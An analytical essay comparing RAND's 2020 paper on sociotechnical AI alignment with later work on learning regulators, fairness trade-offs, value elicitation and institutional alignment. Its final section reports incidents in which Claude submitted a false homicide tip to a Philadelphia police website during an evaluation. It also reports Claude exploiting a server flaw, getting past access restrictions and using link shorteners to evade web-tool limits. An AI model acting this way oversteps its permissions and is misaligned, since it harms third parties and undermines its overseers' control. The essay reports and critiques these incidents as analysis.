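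A regulator that learned by trial and error cut consumer harm under the clear rules from 0.202 to 0.183 on the model's scale, but it changed its rules about 13 times as much as a simpler adaptive regulator did. A design that randomized some audits and also checked for harm directly reduced harm to 0.177, with few rule changes and no extra audits. Most of that gain came from the direct check. As the lender example suggests, the regulator needs some view of the real outcome that the firm can't easily fake. The vague rules that never changed still had the lowest harm, at 0.175. That result partly reflects He's assumptions about the payoffs, including how a rule's clarity affects the harm from loopholes.

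Such learning also has a theoretical limit. Theorists often judge a learner by its *regret*, which here means the regulator's total losses from missed cases and false alarms, minus the losses of the best fixed policy on the same events. But under a different policy, firms would have behaved differently, so the events would not have been the same. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), which models a regulator looking for money laundering, cites a 2012 result that a learner facing an opponent who adapts generally can't be sure of eventually doing as well as the best fixed policy would have done if it had been in force all along.

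The same paper describes a case in which an adapting opponent does no harm. If the regulator commits to acting on early signs of laundering, a launderer's best response is to produce no early signs, which in effect means not laundering. The lender, by contrast, could produce a clean signal and carry on as before. How much a regulator can learn therefore depends heavily on how hard the signal is to fake.

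Experiments with weak rules can also mislead regulators. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes a game between the developer of a general AI model and a company that fine-tunes it. The developer may do only what a rule requires, even when that is less safe than what it would have chosen with no rules. A regulator that tried a weak rule first would then see safety fall, and might give up on regulation when a stricter rule would have worked.

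Two months after RAND's paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues, gave an early demonstration of a regulator that learns. It simulated a small economy in which workers learned how to earn and a planner learned how to tax them. Compared with no taxes, the planner's tax schedule raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent. In one setting of a later version (2021), the planner's taxes produced higher total welfare than economist Emmanuel Saez's standard formula for optimal taxes, by over 8 percent with four workers and over 2 percent with ten.

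Newer simulations use language models as the workers. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 simulated workers different biographies, such as an entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, and let each choose its weekly hours. A language-model planner could change the tax rates once per tax year. With 8 steps in a year, it reached 62 percent of the best achievable welfare, and with 128 steps it reached 90 percent, because workers had time to adjust before the next change. Similarly, a regulator that raises the charge before the lender has finished responding will think the charge doesn't work.

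The 90 percent result took about 47 tax years, a long time to run an experiment in a real country. These workers also can't hide income, so the planner never faces the lender's trick. Results for such planners also differ between simulations. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner beat the Saez formula, while the planner of Karten and colleagues fell 10 to 35 percent short of it. Each team built its own workers and its own version of the formula, so the results give little evidence of which planner would do better in a real economy.

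When the regulated firms are language models, they may also behave less competitively than theory predicts. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), six such firms kept prices about 8 to 20 percent above the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no firm gains by changing only its own plans. Forcing only the largest one or two to make their individual best response to the market brought prices close to that level. But a regulator can enforce such a rule only if it can work out each firm's best response, and a learning regulator is assumed to lack that knowledge.

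Osoba and colleagues rightly limit the idea to goals with measurable outcomes, because a charge per point can't reflect a rejected borrower's right to hear the reasons and to appeal.

### When the people affected disagree

In every version of the regulatory game, the target is already set. Osoba and colleagues doubt that there is usually one correct value for a system to follow, and note that even if there were, people might not agree on it. Someone therefore has to combine people's preferences, get them to state those preferences truthfully and manage the compromise. In 2020, the authors saw sophisticated work on the first task, less on the second and far less on the third.

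The lender example shows why people might misstate what they want. Suppose community groups want a gap of 0, the regulator would accept 8 and the lender wants to keep all 20. Averaging these gives a target of 9.3, but the regulator can get exactly 8 by claiming to want 4. Taking the middle value gives a target of 8, and nobody can pull it closer to their own wish by exaggerating. The middle-value rule works neatly only when the dispute lies along a single scale, and it ignores how much each side has at stake.

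Voting can also harm a minority by faithfully following the majority's wishes. In one simulation by Karten and colleagues, three workers elected the tax planner. Two of them kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off than they were.

Compromise is just as hard when one institution holds several values. Cabreros and colleagues found three principles in the Defense Department's personnel policies: the department should ignore race and sex in people's careers, reward merit, and have forces that reflect the country's population. They translated these into mathematical definitions and warned that an algorithm can't satisfy all three at once.

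Suppose that 40 of 100 candidates in group A are ready for promotion, and 20 of 100 in group B. A tool that picks exactly those people rewards merit perfectly but picks A at twice the rate of B. A tool can equalize both selection rates and error rates for people who deserve promotion, although the report states that this is impossible. For example, it can pick 30 ready candidates from A, and 15 ready and 15 unready ones from B. Each group then gets 30 places, and ready candidates in both have a 75 percent chance of promotion. But 15 ready people miss out while 15 unready ones advance, and the tool has to treat the groups differently, which breaks the first principle. Such trade-offs can be worked out mathematically, but Cabreros and colleagues leave it to policymakers to set the priorities and offer no procedure for settling disputes with the people whose careers are at stake.

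### Back to the single algorithm

The Defense Department report also looks like a clear example of the habit Osoba and his co-authors had admitted to. It includes a diagram of the whole decision process, with a red line around the algorithm marking what the report covers. Cabreros and colleagues write that later human decisions are critical to whether the process is fair but are "not the focus of this report", and they cite the overrides in Allegheny County. Their first recommendation is to audit algorithms.

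The case study ends at the software's prediction. This is partly excusable because the department wasn't yet using machine learning in personnel decisions, so there was no working combination of promotion board and tool to study. The report also judges a tool's risk partly by its use. A promotion score poses little risk if officials use it to direct recruitment money, but a great deal if it reaches a promotion board. Still, the study could have simulated a board that sometimes ignores the prediction.

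Cabreros and colleagues favor algorithms for the practical reason that they are much easier to correct than subjective human judgments, which is probably also why researchers keep returning to them. But suppose a corrected tool recommends 30 people from each of two equally large groups, and the board accepts 90 percent of its recommendations for one group and 60 percent for the other. The board then promotes 27 people from the first group and 18 from the second, but an audit of the software would find nothing wrong.

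## How later sociotechnical work on alignment compares

### What has to be aligned

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues, had already named the mistake of auditing the software but not the promotion board. It called this the "framing trap". Programmers learn to consider a piece of software separately from its surroundings. That works well for writing code, but a court's fairness depends partly on what judges do with a risk score, which an audit of the software alone would miss. The paper describes four other traps: reusing a tool in a setting its designers didn't intend, treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness, overlooking how a new tool changes the people around it, and assuming that a problem needs a technical solution at all.

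Osoba and colleagues reached much the same diagnosis a year after the 2019 paper by Selbst and colleagues. They took their definition of a sociotechnical system from a 2010 article on systems engineering by Gordon Baxter and Ian Sommerville. But Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, also worked on the urn model of predictive policing that RAND uses as evidence. Selbst and colleagues end with questions for designers to ask before building, including whether their framing of the problem includes the right people. RAND's decision map is one way to answer that question for a particular court.

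Deciding how much of the surrounding system to evaluate is harder for a chatbot than for a risk score, because the same model may be used in a clinic, a newsroom and a school. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) proposed evaluating such models at three layers. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often the model's output is false. A human interaction study measures whether people believe the false output, which may depend on who they are and how clearly the product labels it. A systemic impact study looks for effects on, say, trust in the news media, which also depend on whether a country has fact-checking institutions.

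The team, all at Google DeepMind, cite Selbst and colleagues. They also draw on safety engineering, where researchers stopped assuming that testing every component amounts to testing the whole. They collected all the evaluations of generative AI's social and ethical risks that they knew of as of October 10, 2023. Most tested capability, and studies at the other two layers were rare. Coverage had large gaps even for the better-studied risks. Of 83 evaluations of harms such as stereotyping, 60 covered only text, and 17 percent dealt with gender and occupation. Of all the evaluations collected, only four covered audio and none covered video.

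Osoba and colleagues asserted in 2020 that researchers concentrate on the AI tool, and Weidinger and colleagues' counts supported this for generative AI in 2023. Those counts are now three years old. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) have since mapped the gaps again, in evaluations by both developers and outsiders.

Weidinger and colleagues treat institutions mainly as part of the setting in which to judge an AI system. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to align the institutions too. They worry that values get lost on the way from one institution to the next. Someone joins a social media site because they want meaningful connection. The recommendation software records this wish as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and the market looks at quarterly revenue. Each part can do its job well while the connection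 drops out. This resembles RAND's transition cost, except that the system loses the purpose behind a decision, and loses it between organizations as well as within them. (Iason Gabriel, whose 2020 article treated the agent as the thing to align, is a co-author of both this paper and the DeepMind one.)

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats value alignment as a problem of delegation. Economists study how a "principal", such as an employer, can get an "agent", such as an employee, to act in the principal's interest. LaCroix applies this to people who delegate tasks to AI and finds that it can go wrong along three axes. The AI's formal objective may be a poor stand-in for what people want (objectives), people may lack the information to check what the AI is doing (information), or the AI may serve some people at the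 expense of others (principals). LaCroix notes that progress on one axis can set back another. For example, taking more groups' wishes into account can make the objective harder to specify.

LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as models become more general, are used in more settings and affect more kinds of people. On this view, AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, was comparatively easy to align because it had a precise goal and few people had a direct stake in it. This is plausible, but LaCroix offers no measurements to support it.

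The three axes fit predictive policing well. Arrest records are a poor stand-in for crime, residents can't inspect the software, and the police have more say over its goals than residents do. The axes fit Allegheny County's hotline less well, because the question there was why staff rejected the software's advice, and LaCroix mostly describes how an AI can fail the people who rely on it.

### Whose values count

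Osoba and colleagues took no position on which values a system should follow. They left it to research in philosophy and anthropology to find norms that a diverse society could broadly accept.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which capture what people value, why they value it, and how it relates to their other values. They think people's choices are a bad guide to their values, because someone's choice to put career before family doesn't show whether the cause was ambition or social pressure. Written principles can be too vague. For example, "be helpful" doesn't tell a chatbot whether to answer a student's take-home exam.

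Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A chatbot interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, and doesn't settle for "pro-life" or "pro-choice" as an answer. Some people who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up caring about whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser in that situation. Each judgment adds an arrow to a graph, and an algorithm uses the arrows to pick the winning values.

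In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, and RAND's paper has nothing comparable. But the finding is about a way of surveying people, and doesn't show that a chatbot built on the winning values would behave better, let alone that a company or a regulator would adopt them. The method also shifts some of the disagreement to what counts as becoming wiser. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

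Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, look at whether an organization's norms match its members' values. They use "norms" to mean shared expectations, which people may break if they can justify it. Suppose an airline has a strict mask rule and most passengers ignore it. The airline can revise the rule, or the passengers can reconsider how much they value other people's safety. One passenger without a mask may mean nothing, but a steady pattern suggests that norms and values no longer match. Ajmeri and colleagues want software to track such patterns as "misalignment indices" and to prompt people to revise the norm or reconsider their values once the mismatch is large and lasting enough. Nobody has built this yet, and the paper lists six open problems, including how to tell people who agree with a norm from people who obey it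 out of fear.

Osoba and colleagues treated the overrides in Allegheny County as a fault in how staff used the tool. Under Ajmeri and colleagues' approach, the overrides would be a reason to ask whether the rule or the supervisors' priorities should change, without assuming which. That is the better starting point because some of the scores were wrong.

However, an organization can be in equilibrium and still treat outsiders badly. If a police department and its officers all approve of heavy patrols in one neighborhood, the department's norms match its members' values, unless someone counts the residents as members. RAND's definition of alignment is based on society's values, so agreement within the department isn't enough.

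Another option is to agree on a fair procedure instead of on values. LaCroix thinks this could reduce conflict over whose interests count, but points out that a fair procedure can still produce a poor objective that outsiders cannot check.

### Methods and evidence

RAND's paper compares better on method, as the table shows.

| Work | What is to be aligned | Whose values, and how to settle them | Method | Evidence |
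|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osoba and colleagues | Decision systems, mostly within one institution | Society's; left open | Decision map and regulatory game | Two cases from existing research |
| Selbst and colleagues | Software together with its social setting | Depends on the setting and open to dispute | Five traps to check for | Argument and examples |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Generative AI in use | No procedure; starts from known harms | Evaluation at three layers | Survey of evaluations up to October 2023 |
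| Edelman and colleagues | AI and institutions together | What people value on reflection; interviews | Thick models of value | One study of the interviews |
| LaCroix | AI's relation to the people it serves or affects | Everyone affected; negotiation through institutions | Diagnosis along three axes | Argument and known cases |
| Ajmeri and colleagues | An organization's norms and its members' values | Members'; deliberation | Revising norms and prompting reflection | None yet |

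Osoba and colleagues don't explain how to choose values, and they say little about society beyond the single institution and its regulator. They also never test their method, and they report no case in which drawing a decision map led someone to find or fix a fault.

Neither the RAND paper nor any of the later works tests its approach on a working institution, but RAND's proposals are easier to act on. A court administrator could start drawing a decision map now, and a researcher could simulate the regulatory game. LaCroix names the kinds of institution that should oversee AI but doesn't specify how they should make decisions, and the indices that Ajmeri and colleagues propose don't exist.

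The paper has received little attention. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed three citations of it in spring 2026. The real number is probably higher, because Crossref relies on the references that publishers submit, but three is very few for a six-year-old conference paper. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* lists the paper in its references. LaCroix doesn't cite it, although both papers discuss predictive policing and cite the same urn model. Edelman and colleagues open with nearly the same idea as Osoba and colleagues, that AI systems don't exist in a vacuum, but credit it to other work, including Gabriel's 2020 article. The similarities probably arose independently.

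### Is whole-system alignment too broad?

If a bad outcome can be due to the model, the staff, the budget, the law or the market, calling an institution "misaligned" may mean little more than that something went wrong. Such a claim would be hard to test, and nobody in particular would have to fix the problem. Edelman and colleagues concede part of this when they warn that "sociotechnical alignment" could become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance.

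LaCroix goes further and argues that for complex goals, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle. Measuring how far a system is from what people really want requires a precise statement of what they want, and nobody has one for complicated social goals. If the system's designers had such a statement, they could have used it to give the system a better objective in the first place.

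This proves less than it seems to, because a measure can be good enough to test a system even if it would not work as the system's objective. In the Colorado child-welfare trial, researchers counted children's later hospital admissions for injuries. The screening team can't know that number on the day of a call, and it leaves out much of what matters to a family. But researchers can still use it to show that one way of working is better than another in an important respect.

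This suggests that the best reply to the charge of breadth is that a system can be broad while each test of it is narrow. Each test would cover one institution, one outcome and one comparison, and name a person who has to act on the result. For a promotion board, the test might be whether it accepts the tool's recommendations at similar rates for equally qualified candidates from two groups, and the head of the board could be responsible for acting on the result. LaCroix helps with larger questions of responsibility by matching institutions to problems. Regulators and liability law can limit the objectives an AI system may be given, audits and incident reports can give outsiders information, and public consultation can widen the range of people whose interests are considered.

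The complaint is persuasive against the most ambitious proposals. Edelman and colleagues suggest that intermediaries could bargain on behalf of thousands of consumers and pay an AI company according to how much it helps those consumers flourish. Like the lender in the regulatory game, the company could profit by raising the measured score without improving anyone's life, and Edelman and colleagues list how to resist such manipulation among their open questions. RAND's focus on one institution looks sensible by comparison because it limits the work to something that could be tested.

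### A tool that picks its own tasks

Limiting the analysis to one institution makes sense only if the tools are also confined to it. Osoba and colleagues describe sociotechnical systems as combining people and organizations that adapt with tools that are "relatively static". Their policing example doesn't fully fit this description, because the software keeps learning from new records. But the software still serves one police department and does one job.

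On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude submitted a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, 81 days after Claude submitted the form.

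Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of incident. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

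The model was partly at fault for the false tip. Someone asked to try out a random web page would normally see that they shouldn't experiment with a murder tip line. Anthropic agrees that Claude shouldn't have submitted forms like this and is changing its training in response to the incidents.

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. That doesn't seem to fit the Philadelphia case, where Claude made up a task and completed it. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with Anthropic, which ran the exercise on live pages, chose them at random and left Claude able to submit what it wrote. Using offline copies would have kept the tip from reaching the police site however Claude behaved. Anthropic was also at fault for the delay, because it was responsible for monitoring its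 own experiment and warning anyone affected. It has since repaired the system rather than the model, by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Claude didn't have to learn anything between pages for this to happen, so in one sense it was as static as RAND assumed, but its job changed with every page. A risk score does one job at one decision point, so someone can mark it on a map and follow what happens next. Claude connected an experiment at Anthropic to a murder case in Philadelphia. A map of the police department would not have shown that link, because the police had never chosen to use Claude. The spam filter kept the tip from investigators, but it also left them with no reason to suspect anything until Anthropic contacted them. A useful map for a tool like this would have to start with everything the tool can reach, which here included any website with a form.
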